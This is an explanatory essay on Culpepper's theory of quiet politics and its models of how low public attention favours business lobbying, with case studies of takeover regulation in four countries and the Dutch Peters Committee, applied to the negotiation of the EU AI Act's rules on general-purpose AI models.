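# Quiet politics and corporate lobbying: why low public attention favours business influence over technology regulation

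## What quiet politics is, and the European rules it is used to explain

Quiet politics is the making of laws and regulations on subjects that few voters follow, where organised business usually gets the rules it prefers. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed the idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers (purchases of a company against the wishes of its managers). In the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he summarises his main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." His argument is also one explanation for why the duties on makers of large AI models shrank during closed negotiations over the AI Act of 2024, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

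### Salience, quiet politics and noisy politics

The book review *Quiet politics* quotes Culpepper's definition of salience as the importance of an issue to the average voter relative to other political issues. Income tax is highly salient because nearly every working voter pays it, a change shows up on the next payslip, and a party that misjudges the subject can lose an election over it. The rule on whether a company's directors may block a hostile takeover bid has very low salience, since most voters could not say what their country's rule is and hardly anyone chooses a party because of it.

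Decisions on high-salience issues are noisy politics, in which parties and officials watch voters and adjust. On low-salience issues they have little reason to do so, and expertise, access and the deference of legislators and reporters matter more than votes. In all four countries Culpepper studied, the managers of large firms got the takeover rules they wanted, often against substantial political opposition, and he finds that the party in government does not explain the differences between countries. Companies are not the only groups that benefit from low public attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, which revisits the theory ten years later, Culpepper (2021) accepts evidence from Denmark that strong trade unions use the same tools.

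Salience is a matter of degree and can change over time. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, give British membership of the European Union as an example. When YouGov asked British adults in March 2014 for their top three concerns at the next general election, 13% mentioned Europe. The Conservatives then won the 2015 election on a promise of a referendum, and Brexit became the defining issue of British politics. Business groups argued that the withdrawal terms needed detailed technical work out of public view, but they could not make the subject quiet again. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that no policy area is quiet by nature. A scandal or a crisis can make it noisy, and so can people who lose from a quiet deal and seek allies, though this is less likely the more technical the issue is. A law that takes three years to negotiate may therefore be quiet at some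 times and noisy at others, and some of its clauses may be noisy while others remain quiet.

Issues with low salience can still have high stakes. Takeovers lead to layoffs and reorganisations, and they undo bargains between workers and managers. Culpepper chose the subject partly because it matters so much yet rarely gets public attention. An employee who loses a job after a takeover is affected by the rule even if they have never heard of it. Culpepper's later article concludes that because voters have limited attention, they can discipline politicians on only a few issues, far fewer than the number that matter for running an economy.

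### Why an opinion in a poll is not salience

If a pollster asks whether governments should regulate AI strictly, most people will choose an answer. That answer gives their position. It does not show whether they would notice what the government did, or hold it against anyone. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the two with the standard model of how voters judge politicians, which in its simplest form is

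U_i = a + B · Σ_j b_ij |S_ij − Q_j| + u_i

Here U_i is voter i's satisfaction with a politician, S_ij is what the voter wants on issue j, and Q_j is the politician's position on it. The constant a is a starting level, and u_i covers everything else that affects the voter's judgement. B is negative, so distance between the voter's and politician's positions reduces the voter's satisfaction. The weight b_ij is how much the voter cares about issue j. Each voter's weights add up to 1, so salience is relative, and a voter who starts to care more about one issue must care less about another.

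An example with invented numbers shows how much the weight matters. If B is −1 and positions are measured on a ten-point scale, a voter who stands 8 points from the government on AI rules but gives AI a weight of 0.01 marks the government down by 0.08. If the same voter stands 2 points away on income tax and gives it a weight of 0.3, the markdown is 0.6. The disagreement about AI is four times as wide but lowers the voter's rating of the government by less than a seventh as much. A poll on AI regulation measures S but not b, which politicians need to know if they want to keep their seats.

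The weights also help to explain why popular measures fail. In an explainer for the political science site Good Authority (2024), Alexander Kustov and James Dennison give the examples of gun control and legal immigration reform in the United States. Both have majority support in polls, but both run into smaller groups of voters who care intensely and vote accordingly. These cases differ from quiet politics because the winners are vocal groups of voters, but in both situations the majority has an opinion and gives the issue little weight.

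The weight is hard to measure. Surveys usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and Wlezien objects that the answers mix up how important an issue is with how badly things are going. In the model's terms, respondents name the issue for which weight times distance is largest. His figures for the United States from 1973 to 2000 support this: more people named the economy when economic indicators weakened, and more named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia rose. An issue can also drop down the list because something else got worse. If almost nobody names AI in a survey, that is evidence that AI is few people's greatest worry, but much weaker evidence that they would not care about AI if it became the central issue in an election.

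### Instrumental and structural power

Business influence has two sources, and public attention may affect them differently. Instrumental power comes from what business does, such as lobbying, supplying expertise, giving to campaigns or hiring former officials. Structural power comes from governments' dependence on business for investment, jobs or technology, and exists whether or not business lobbies. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke compare business to a poker player. Its structural power is the hand of cards, and its instrumental power is everything else, from a good poker face to the other players' hope that the winner will one day offer them a job.

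Their case is the bank rescues of 2008, in which the banks with the stronger lobby did not get the better deal. American banks had the larger lobbying operation and gave more money to politicians. Yet the US Treasury got all the major banks to accept state capital, including healthy ones that did not want the government as a shareholder, because those banks expected to earn their future income in the American market and could not risk defying its regulators. In Britain, one large bank that earned most of its revenue abroad refused state capital, and the government's plan to recapitalise the whole industry collapsed. Structural power often requires no action from firms, as when ministers drop a policy because they expect firms to invest elsewhere, but the British bank had to use its power openly.

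States and businesses depend on each other. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, observes that older theories, which stressed only the state's need for capital, had trouble explaining why business so often loses. A company that needs access to a large market is vulnerable to whoever regulates that market. In a 2017 profile, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Pepper Culpepper*, he also argues that high salience can offset the structural advantages of business, so his claim covers structural power as well as lobbying. In research on AI rules, structural power can be harder to document than lobbying. Meetings and position papers leave records, but a minister may worry, without any prompting from a lobbyist, that a promising national company will fall behind, and may leave no record of that worry.

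### Why influence is hard to measure

A rule that business likes may have come about for reasons other than business influence. The government or voters may have wanted it all along, or officials may have decided that a stricter version would not work. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, explains why researchers find it difficult to separate these causes from business influence. Groups work through several channels, including direct lobbying, public campaigns, the choice of decision-makers and structural power, and no single method measures them all. Groups also work against each other, so one that seems to have lost may have prevented something it would have liked even less. If companies shape a proposal before it is published, they have no need to lobby afterwards, and a researcher who starts from the published text will find hardly any lobbying.

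Studies in this literature often use one of two methods. One is preference attainment, which measures lobbying success by how close the final rule is to what a group asked for. It works across many laws at once and picks up influence that nobody observed, but a close match does not prove that the group caused it.

Researchers use process tracing to test what caused a decision by reconstructing it step by step from documents and interviews. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, treating the suspects as hypotheses and the clues as evidence that varies in how much it can prove.

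Two of Collier's tests are useful for a law like the AI Act. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" can be rejected, but passing does not confirm it. For instance, if lobbying caused a change in the text, the lobbyists must have asked for the change before the negotiators made it. A "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does not rule the explanation out. An amendment that repeats a company's unusual wording, found nowhere else, would come close to a smoking gun.

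Dür expects that process tracing will tend to understate influence, because a gap in the record can look like proof that nothing happened, and that preference attainment will tend to overstate it, because it can credit a group with an outcome that had other causes. He recommends combining the two methods. He also warns against setting too high a standard for influence, and cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and fended it off. The study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because its influence touched only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential, and in quiet politics those aims very often concern technical questions.

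### The AI Act and how the EU made it

Most EU laws begin with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each decide what amendments they want. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue to agree on the final text, which the Parliament and the Council vote on. The public can watch the Parliament debate and vote but cannot watch a trilogue. Once the law is adopted, the Commission issues guidelines and supervisors decide what the text requires in practice.

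The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law's four levels of risk, which depend mainly on what people use an AI system for. The law now bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs or scores exams. The remaining systems pose little or no risk.

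General-purpose AI models fit badly into that scheme. These models, called "foundation models" in earlier drafts of the Act, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many different products. One language model may answer customers for a bank, summarise notes for a hospital and write code for a software firm, so its maker cannot say in advance which level of risk applies. The Act therefore gives such models their own chapter. It adds duties for systemic-risk models, and it presumes that a model is one if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

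*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says the Act's main difficulty is its breadth, since one law has to cover spam filters, self-driving vehicles and general-purpose models. Its supervisory structure is correspondingly large. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, alongside an AI Board, a Scientific Panel, an Advisory Forum and at least 27 national authorities. Few voters could name these bodies, but much of what a company must do under the law depends on their decisions.

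Culpepper's theory predicts this kind of obscurity in a technical field, but by the spring of 2023 the risks of AI were front-page news. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a text that required every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce the risks it posed. The trilogue negotiators reached a deal that December. The final law kept such duties only for providers of systemic-risk models and gave other providers lighter ones, mostly about documentation and copyright.

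On a simple reading of Culpepper's sentence, the companies should have had little influence over the rules, because attention to AI was high. But voters can follow news about AI closely without knowing about a clause on model evaluation. If so, the talks were still quiet politics. Or public attention may have mattered little, because some governments wanted European model-makers to grow and did not need lobbyists to persuade them.

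## Theory: why an inattentive public gives organised business an advantage

The idea that public attention weakens business is older than Culpepper's book. E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a political conflict depends on how many people join it. He compared politics to a street fight with a crowd. The crowd is far larger than the two fighters, so whoever it sides with will probably win. The fighter who is ahead therefore wants the crowd to stay out, while the one who is losing wants it to join. In the same way, a company on good terms with a ministry's officials gains by keeping a dispute over regulation between itself and them, while its opponents gain by taking the dispute to the newspapers or parliament.

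### Why people who lose from a rule stay out of the fight

Schattschneider explains why business would want a dispute to stay small, and the economist Mancur Olson explained why onlookers so rarely join in unprompted, even when some of them are losing money. In an invented example in the spirit of his *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), repealing a rule would earn ten companies €10 million each and cost 100 million consumers €2 each. The consumers would lose twice as much in total as the companies gain. Yet a company that spends €1 million on lobbying for repeal comes out ahead even if it pays the whole bill alone. A consumer who spends an afternoon writing to a member of parliament gives up time worth more than €2, barely changes the odds, and would have kept the €2 anyway if other people's letters had stopped the repeal. Most consumers therefore leave the writing to others.

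Some large groups still organise. Olson argued that their associations attract members with benefits that outsiders cannot get, such as insurance or professional advice, and lobby as a secondary activity. Trade unions and motoring clubs can do this more easily than people who share a mild interest in safe software.

George Stigler, another economist, treated regulation as something that politicians supply and industries obtain in exchange for votes and money. He concluded in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*, that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Stigler was thinking mainly of rules that industries want, such as limits on new competitors, but his reasoning also applies to companies that lobby for lighter duties. In both cases, a few firms collect the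 gain and the losses fall on a large public.

Dickinson applies this reasoning to technology law and expects firms like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson therefore concludes that legislators should write fewer laws for particular technologies and rely on general law instead. Culpepper also worries about business influence, but his remedy is more public attention.

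Stigler's theory does not easily explain laws that passed despite industry opposition, such as the American car safety and clean air laws of the 1960s and 1970s. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained them in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who pays for a rule and who benefits. If a few firms benefit and everyone pays a little, the result is client politics, and the firms usually win. If everyone benefits a little and a few firms pay a lot, passing the rule requires a political entrepreneur, someone who makes the public care about it, as Ralph Nader did for car safety. Wilson expected open conflict between organised groups when costs and benefits both fall on small groups, and ordinary majority politics when both are spread widely.

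A duty on AI companies to test their models concentrates costs on a few firms and spreads the benefit across the public, so by Wilson's reasoning it takes a policy entrepreneur to pass it. Weakening the same duty later, in a closed negotiation, resembles client politics. A bill can go through both stages within a year, and the entrepreneur may have moved on to another subject by the second.

Gormley, in an article of 1986, crossed salience with technical complexity and gave each combination a name.

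| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |
| **Low salience** | Street-level politics | Board room politics |

Elected politicians and citizens' groups can fight over smoking in restaurants in a hearing room, because anyone can follow the dispute. The public also cares about the safety of a new drug, but specialists have to judge it. When a matter is technical and hardly anyone else follows it, companies and officials settle it in the board room. Street-level inspectors decide much of what a simple and obscure rule means in practice.

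Complexity helps business even when voters are watching. A politician who wants to please voters on AI safety still needs someone to explain what a model evaluation can detect and how much it costs, and the people who know often work for the companies. More public attention would move such a rule from "board room" politics to "operating room" politics, where voters are watching but experts still have a large say.

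### How a politician weighs voters against lobbies

Economists have turned this reasoning into models of a politician who wants to win elections. *Legislators and Interest Groups* (Denzau and Munger, 1986) derives a "supply price" for policy, roughly what a lobby must offer to make a legislator's effort on its behalf worthwhile. The price depends on what voters in the home district want and on how productive the legislator's effort is, which varies with ability, priorities and committee seats. Lobbies therefore look for legislators whose voters are indifferent to the policy. When voters do care, lobbies must offer their representative more, so those voters have some influence even without organising.

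Uninformed voters may also have some protection. Rival candidates and journalists have their own reasons to expose a legislator who works against the district, according to the summary of the argument in Wikisum's *Denzau and Munger*, a set of unsigned student notes. A politician may therefore be careful even on an issue that voters would not rate as important in a survey, because they could hear about it before the next election. Business benefits most from low public attention when politicians expect it to last.

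Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, show how much weight voters and lobbies get. Two parties compete for seats in a parliament. Informed voters know the parties' positions and vote for the one they prefer. Uninformed voters cannot judge the policy in question, but campaign advertising can sway some of them. A lobby offers each party money that varies with the party's position. With one lobby that pays only what it must, each party ends up choosing the policy p that maximises

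φ · W_j(p) + [(1 − α) f / (α h)] · W(p)

The symbols are:

- W_j(p) is the total welfare of the lobby's members under policy p.
- W(p) is the average welfare of informed voters.
- φ is the chance that the party's programme becomes law.
- α is the share of voters who are uninformed, so 1 − α is the informed share.
- f measures how many informed voters are close to indifferent between the parties on other grounds, and so would switch for a better policy.
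- h measures how effectively campaign spending wins uninformed voters.

The formula follows from what a party needs in return for taking an unpopular position. If p* is the policy that informed voters like best, a party that moves from p* to p loses a share of the vote equal to (1 − α) f [W(p*) − W(p)]. Each unit of campaign money wins back a share αh, so to leave the party no worse off, the lobby must pay the lost share divided by αh. The lobby picks the policy that maximises its expected gain, φW_j(p), minus this payment. The payment rises as voters' welfare, W(p), falls, so a policy that is worse for voters costs the lobby more.

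If 90% of voters are uninformed, (1 − α)/α is 0.11. If half are uninformed, it is 1, so informed voters' welfare counts nine times as much. Grossman and Helpman apply the formula to a tax on a polluting industry. The tax that suits the average voter equals the damage d from each unit of output, but the parties propose

t = d − φ · [α h / ((1 − α) f)] · (x / x′)

where x is the industry's output and x′ is how much output rises when the price it receives goes up by one euro. With invented values of d = €10, φ = 0.5, f = h and x/x′ = €2, the tax is €1 when 90% of voters are uninformed and €9 when half are. The industry does not need to abolish the tax to do well. It needs the rate to be low, and few voters would know what the rate should have been.

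Salience enters the model through both α and f, because a voter can know about a rule without basing their vote on it. News coverage of the rule lowers α. If voters are deeply divided over other matters, f is small, and few will change their vote over pollution or AI even if they are well informed. The weight b in Wlezien's model of voting plays a similar role.

In Grossman and Helpman's model, lobbies have no effect when every voter is informed. Lobbies also offset one another, however ignorant the voters are, if every voter belongs to exactly one lobby and informed voters are typical of the electorate. The parties then choose the policy that is best for voters as a whole. The mathematics applies equally to groups other than companies. In another example, a union of workers pushes both parties to propose a minimum wage. Business has the advantage only because it is more often organised.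 The model takes the organised groups as given, so Olson's work is needed to explain why business organises more often.

Ponzetto (2010) explains in *Special Interests*, a set of lecture slides, why uninformed voters cannot protect themselves by assuming the worst. Suppose they correctly guess that both parties will favour the industry. A party that improved its offer to these voters would win none of them, since they would not notice, and it would lose support from informed voters who preferred the old policy. In Ponzetto's model, each group of voters counts in proportion to its chance of being informed, which can vary by issue. Farmers know about farm subsidies and airline staff know about landing slots, so each group may win on its own issue while losing a little on all the others.

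These models depend on campaign money, which is their weakest point. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that contributions are a form of political participation and do not buy policy. Goldberg and Maggi tested an earlier Grossman–Helpman model on American trade barriers. Grossman and Helpman (2000) report in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* that the model fitted the data, but that the estimates implied policymakers gave general welfare a high weight. European Commission officials do not run for election, so a model of campaign finance can apply to them only by analogy.

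Lobbying can work without money or persuasion. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start from the fact that legislators have less time and staff than they need. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft amendments and news of who is likely to vote which way reduces the effort needed to work on an issue, so the legislator does more work on it. The lobbyist helps legislators who already agree. Denzau and Munger would expect lobbyists to approach legislators whose voters do not care about the issue, whereas Hall and Deardorff would expect them to approach allies. Frequent meetings between a company and a sympathetic minister are therefore poor evidence that the company changed the minister's mind. The company may still have changed the law, because a workable draft can help a minister who already agreed to achieve more.

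### A worked example: how much attention is enough

An invented example shows how public attention can reverse a politician's choice. In a country of one million voters, supporters of a strict rule on AI models outnumber opponents by 20 percentage points. Only some voters are attentive, meaning they know what the politician does about the rule. Attentive voters divide over the rule in the same way as everyone else, and one in ten of them bases their vote on it.

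If every voter were attentive, backing the strict rule would gain the politician 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 20,000 votes, net of the votes it lost. If only a share a is attentive, the gain is 20,000 × a. An industry lobby offers help worth 3,000 votes to a politician who backs a weaker rule, so the strict rule is the better choice only if

20,000 × a > 3,000, that is, a > 0.15

If 5% of voters follow the issue, the strict rule is worth 1,000 votes to the politician, who accepts the lobby's help. If 40% follow it, the rule is worth 8,000 votes and the politician turns the help down. Voters' opinions of the rule are the same in both cases, so a poll would give the same result.

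The 15% threshold depends on the other numbers. If the lobby's help were worth 6,000 votes, the threshold would be 30%. If supporters led by only 2 points, the strict rule could gain at most 2,000 votes, and the lobby would win even if every voter were paying attention. The result also depends on the assumption about who is attentive. The first people to notice an obscure rule may be employees of the companies it affects, in which case the strict rule would lose votes if attention rose slightly.

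If opponents of the strict rule instead outnumber supporters by 20 points, backing it costs the politician 20,000 × a votes as well as the lobby's help. The politician prefers the weak rule at every level of attention, and the preference grows stronger as attention rises. Companies in that position should welcome public debate, and sometimes they start it. Morgan and Ibsen describe how German banks campaigned against EU capital requirements by arguing that small and medium-sized firms would get less credit. The final requirements were looser. Attention therefore hurts business only where most voters want something that business opposes, or would want it once they heard the arguments.

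### Culpepper's tools of quiet politics

The formal models put everything a lobby offers into a single number. Culpepper, according to the review *Quiet politics*, argues that managers in a quiet negotiation rely mainly on their lobbying capacity and on the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise. Lobbying capacity includes the staff to follow a subject for years and comment on every draft. Deference means that a legislator tends to believe a manager who says a clause is unworkable. Rival politicians and activist investors have nothing comparable to offer while voters take little interest.

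That deference gives business a formal role through seats on working groups and expert committees. A government that finds a subject too technical may hand it to a committee, and Culpepper notes that firms appoint many of the members or supply their own managers. In Britain and the Netherlands, committees with strong business representation wrote codes of conduct for companies. The members set the terms of the debate before any legislator has to take a position. Officials may see such committees as a sensible way to get competent advice, and they often are, so their bias towards business is hard to object to.

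Business can also frame an issue through the press. Journalists covering a takeover bid want a source who understands it and can give them a good quote, and executives can do both. Framing remains useful after an issue attracts public attention. Culpepper cites a Swiss popular vote on an inheritance tax, in which business associations called the tax a killer of small and medium-sized companies, newspapers took up the phrase, and public opinion turned against the proposal.

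These tools depend on respect for expertise, which politicians can withdraw. During the Brexit campaign, the British minister Michael Gove said people had had enough of experts. Culpepper regards such populist attacks as a threat to business because they turn expertise and membership of the elite into liabilities. But he adds that populist parties in government make backroom deals with companies as readily as other parties do.

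Culpepper also sorts policymaking by salience and by whether the institutions are formal (laws and regulators) or informal (codes, conventions and private agreements). Political parties fight over salient issues that require legislation. When informal rules govern a salient issue, organised groups such as unions and employers bargain over it while the public follows the result. Low-salience legislation is mostly a negotiation between officials and the interest groups they deal with regularly. Business has the most freedom where salience is low and the rules are informal, because managers can then write the rules themselves and need only keep the state from intervening.

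### When business should be expected to win

Together, these theories give five conditions under which organised business should dominate. The first is low public attention, which reduces the number of votes at stake. Low attention alone is not enough, because politicians or their civil servants may agree with the public.

Technical complexity makes an issue harder to learn about, so politicians depend more on people who already understand it. It also helps keep public attention low. A journalist can explain a ban on face recognition in one sentence but needs several paragraphs to explain who must document a model's training process, and an editor may not allow that much space.

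Business unity matters because officials hear competing views when companies are divided. Culpepper argues that expert committees favour business unchallenged unless companies disagree among themselves, in which case the committee settles the dispute. But unity across all of business also has a disadvantage. The political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business association, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, because the issues on which all of business will work together often attract a lot of public attention. Business is probably in the strongest position when one industry agrees on an issue and other industries have no opinion.

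An informal venue keeps opponents and reporters away. According to Political Quarterly, the small community that follows a technical policy will surely include the people with the strongest interests in the outcome. However, a venue can be formal in law but hidden in practice, as a trilogue is. Whether outsiders can see and join the negotiation may predict who wins better than the legal status of the result does.

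The remaining condition is that business faces no expert opponent. A lobby's advice is useful to a policymaker but suspect because, as Grossman and Helpman stress, the lobby has a stake in the decision. If university researchers or a consumer group can check a company's claim that a safety test is impossible, the official can compare the two accounts, even if no voters are watching. Business could then lose in quiet politics. Such a loss would count against a crude version of the theory, in which low salience always means business wins, but would fit the version with all five conditions.

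Structural power needs fewer of these conditions because it can work without lobbying. Anyone citing the five conditions to explain a particular law therefore has to show that companies used the access and expertise the conditions gave them.

### Two theories in which attention matters less

Culpepper places his argument between two opposed accounts of capitalist democracy. In *Democracy and Prosperity* (2020), Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue that business is politically weak in advanced economies and that economic policy is set by decisive voters, whose support a government needs for a majority. Many of these voters have skills that leading industries require, and advanced companies cannot easily move away from the clusters of skilled workers they depend on. Governments can therefore impose competition and regulation on firms, and voters reward governments that deliver growth. On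 this account, business often gets policies it likes because those voters also want a successful economy.

Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson take almost the reverse view in *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), a study of why the highest American incomes rose so steeply. They treat politics as combat between organisations and think elections get too much attention. From the 1970s, business built up its organisations while unions declined, and it used them both to change laws and to block changes. Hacker and Pierson use the term "drift" for what happens when a market outgrows its old regulation and a lobby can block every update. The public then sees no decision to be angry about. They would not expect a few weeks of headlines to undo a decades-long advantage in money and staff.

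In the worked example, Iversen and Soskice would say that the lobby's 3,000 votes are a small matter next to voters' judgement of how the economy is doing. Hacker and Pierson would doubt that the number stays at 3,000, because a rich lobby can offer more when the public begins to watch. For a rule that most voters want and business opposes, the three accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Few voters follow the issue | Many voters follow it | What would change the outcome |
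|---|---|---|---|
| Iversen and Soskice | The rule serves decisive voters' economic interests | Much the same rule | A change in what decisive voters need from the economy |
| Culpepper | Business usually gets the rule it wants | Business often loses | More public attention |
| Hacker and Pierson | Business wins | Business usually still wins, perhaps after a symbolic concession | Stronger organisations on the other side |

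Culpepper agrees with Iversen and Soskice that voters can discipline governments, though only on the few issues they follow. He also agrees with Hacker and Pierson that resources are unequal, but denies that this decides every dispute. His account therefore depends on the media, since voters influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention, and they follow issues through the news. This link between voters and government may be weakening. If people on opposite political sides read about different events, a scandal can get heavy coverage in the news that half the country reads without the other half hearing about it.

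Researchers can tell the three accounts apart only in cases where voters and business want different things, because all three predict a light rule when both groups want one. Researchers also need independent evidence of what decisive voters want. Without it, a defender of Iversen and Soskice can treat any result that favours business as proof that those voters wanted growth. An opinion poll is not enough, because it does not show which issues decide people's votes.

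## Case studies of company and bank regulation

Culpepper's main evidence comes from takeover rules in four countries. At the start of the 1990s, large companies in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were hard to buy against their managers' wishes. French, German and Japanese firms relied mostly on friendly companies and banks that held their shares and would not sell to a raider, while Dutch firms relied on legal devices. Foreign investors then pressed all four countries to open their companies to takeovers. By the mid-2000s France had an active takeover market, but managers in the other three countries still had strong protection.

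Culpepper's explanation for the difference is that managers wanted different things in different countries and got them.

| | What managers of large firms wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| **France** | Freedom to restructure and to buy other companies, even if they became targets themselves | Protective shareholdings dissolved in the late 1990s, and hostile bids became a normal risk |
| **Germany** | Protection, especially after Vodafone bought Mannesmann in 2000 | A 2001 law that lets managers resist a bid if their supervisory board agrees |
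| **Netherlands** | To keep their legal defences | The defences stayed |
| **Japan** | New defences, as friendly shareholders sold their stakes | Government guidelines of 2005 that accepted "poison pills", which dilute a hostile bidder's stake |

The French change began inside companies. After the insurer AXA took over its rival UAP in 1996, it sold many of the stakes that had protected other large firms from takeover, and other shareholders did the same. In Japan, the internet company Livedoor made a surprise bid for control of a broadcaster in early 2005, and the affair led the news for weeks. The guidelines that followed came from a study group at the economy ministry, and hundreds of companies soon adopted defences. Japanese managers got their way while takeovers were in the news, but most of the coverage was about the bidder, and few viewers can have known about the guidelines.

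### Why Culpepper rejects parties and coalitions as causes

Governing parties do not seem to have decided takeover rules in France or Germany. Culpepper (2012), in *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany*, quotes the French prime minister Dominique de Villepin calling in 2005 for "a veritable economic patriotism." French politicians talked this way while their country's takeover market became the most open of the four. In Germany, Gerhard Schröder's government accepted a draft EU directive in 2000 that would have limited takeover defences. The same parties were still in government in 2001, when it turned against the directive after the heads of large companies complained. The European Parliament rejected the directive that July on a tied vote.

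The Dutch Liberal Party (VVD), which was in government from 1994 to 2006, wanted to weaken takeover defences. Institutional investors, such as pension funds, lobbied for the same reforms. Yet a well-organised managers' lobby defeated them every time, as Culpepper writes in *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition* (2010).

Another explanation is that managers and workers, who both have reasons to fear a hostile buyer, joined forces against shareholders. One would expect such a coalition in the Netherlands, which is known for its bargains between employers and unions. Culpepper calls it a myth and credits the managers alone. Eurofound's *Corporate governance* (1998), a report from the EU agency for living and working conditions, gives the idea more support. It says that employers and unions both rather liked takeover defences, and that unions and works councils had so far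 sided with their own managers against bidders. Even if the unions did little to help the managers win, they were the group best able to start a public campaign against them. The issue stayed quiet partly because the unions agreed with the managers and had no wish to start one.

### The Peters Committee

The Dutch managers' methods are easiest to see in a voluntary code of 1997. The Amsterdam stock exchange and the VEUO, an association of listed companies, set up a committee to write standards of good practice. Jaap Peters, a former head of the insurer Aegon, chaired it. Amsterdam Exchanges' *Members Of The Corporate Governance Commission* (1996) lists the other members. The VEUO nominated three, from Unilever, the publisher Wolters Kluwer and the copier maker Océ. An investors' platform nominated three more, two from pension funds and one a former director of the shareholders' association.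 The unions had no seat on the committee. An official of the exchange served as secretary, and a lawyer, a professor and an accountant gave advice.

The committee's remit is better evidence that managers controlled it than its membership, since companies and investors had equal numbers of nominees. The agreement between the exchange and the VEUO limited the work on investors' rights to "cases where there is no question of a takeover threat," which took the managers' most important issue off the agenda before the committee first met.

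*Corporate Governance in Nederland* (1997), the final report of the Commissie Corporate Governance, contains forty recommendations. One is that no more than one former executive should sit on the supervisory board, the separate body that oversees a Dutch company's managers. Others are that supervisory directors should not receive share options, and that investors who hold 1% of the capital, or shares worth 500,000 guilders, should be able to put a topic on the annual meeting's agenda.

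The committee proposed no changes to the law except on the tax treatment of share buybacks. It took the existing rules on takeover defences as given and left employees' interests out of its discussions. A company could reject a recommendation if it explained why. Some commenters on the draft found this too noncommittal, but the committee replied that public expectations would push companies to comply. It asked for a single check on compliance, without value judgements, and wanted companies to have a fair chance before anyone discussed legislation. The mottoes at the front of its report include a remark by Diderot that Dutch trade rules were excellent because the merchants had written them.

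In *Kabinetsreactie op het rapport van de Monitoring Commissie Corporate Governance*, the Dutch cabinet's response to the check, the finance minister, Zalm (1999), reports the results. Of 208 listed companies, 159 took part. They largely followed the recommendations on how boards should work and what they should disclose. For example, 136 companies let shareholders vote on the directors' conduct separately from the annual accounts, or planned to. They were much less willing to give shareholders influence. Only 16 adopted the right to add agenda items as the committee had recommended, although 60 accepted the 1% threshold. Only 13 had no takeover defences.

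According to the review *Quiet politics*, Culpepper reports that companies essentially ignored the recommendations. Zalm's figures suggest, more narrowly, that companies accepted the recommendations that required managers to give up little and mostly ignored those that would have reduced managers' power.

Investors seem to have expected little from the code. *The Role of Self-Regulation in Corporate Governance* (de Jong, DeJong and colleagues, 2000) found almost no change in how Dutch listed companies were run between 1996 and 1997. It also examined share prices around eleven events, including the committee's creation and its final report. Prices moved significantly only when the compliance results came out, falling by 0.7% on average, perhaps because investors were disappointed. The study covers only the first months after the final report, so it cannot rule out slower effects.

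Scholars of corporate finance treat the Peters Committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper counts it as a success for managers, because their highest priority was to keep their takeover defences and they kept them. The code also gave politicians a reason to wait. (The AI Act's Code of Practice is voluntary too, but it helps companies show that they meet duties already in law.)

The managers did not get everything they wanted. Zalm, a VVD politician, promised laws on agenda rights, separate votes and the use of takeover defences in normal times. On hostile bids, however, he started from the principle that a company must be able to protect itself. The cabinet's bill on such bids would have let a court lift a company's defences only if the buyer had held 70% of the shares for at least a year, and a bidder able to do that has little need of such a law.

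### Executive pay: the same managers under public scrutiny

Pay was the one part of the Dutch debate that had attracted public attention. Rising share prices had made managers' share options extremely valuable. Eurofound reports that the unions were outraged, and that their leaders found it hard to persuade members to accept wage restraint while managers made such gains. The Peters Committee had asked companies to publish separate totals for the pay of current and former directors, but fewer than 80 of the 159 companies did so. Zalm responded by promising a law requiring companies to publish each director's pay.

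German managers had a similar experience. A voluntary code asked companies to publish each director's pay, but many large companies refused. In 2005, while prosecutors were pursuing former Mannesmann directors over bonuses linked to the company's sale to Vodafone, the German parliament made publication compulsory. In 2001, managers from the same large companies had kept their takeover defences.

Culpepper's chapter on executive pay uses this kind of contrast. The managers' organisations are much the same, but more voters are watching. That attention gives business journalists a reason to learn the technical details, so managers lose their near-monopoly on expertise.

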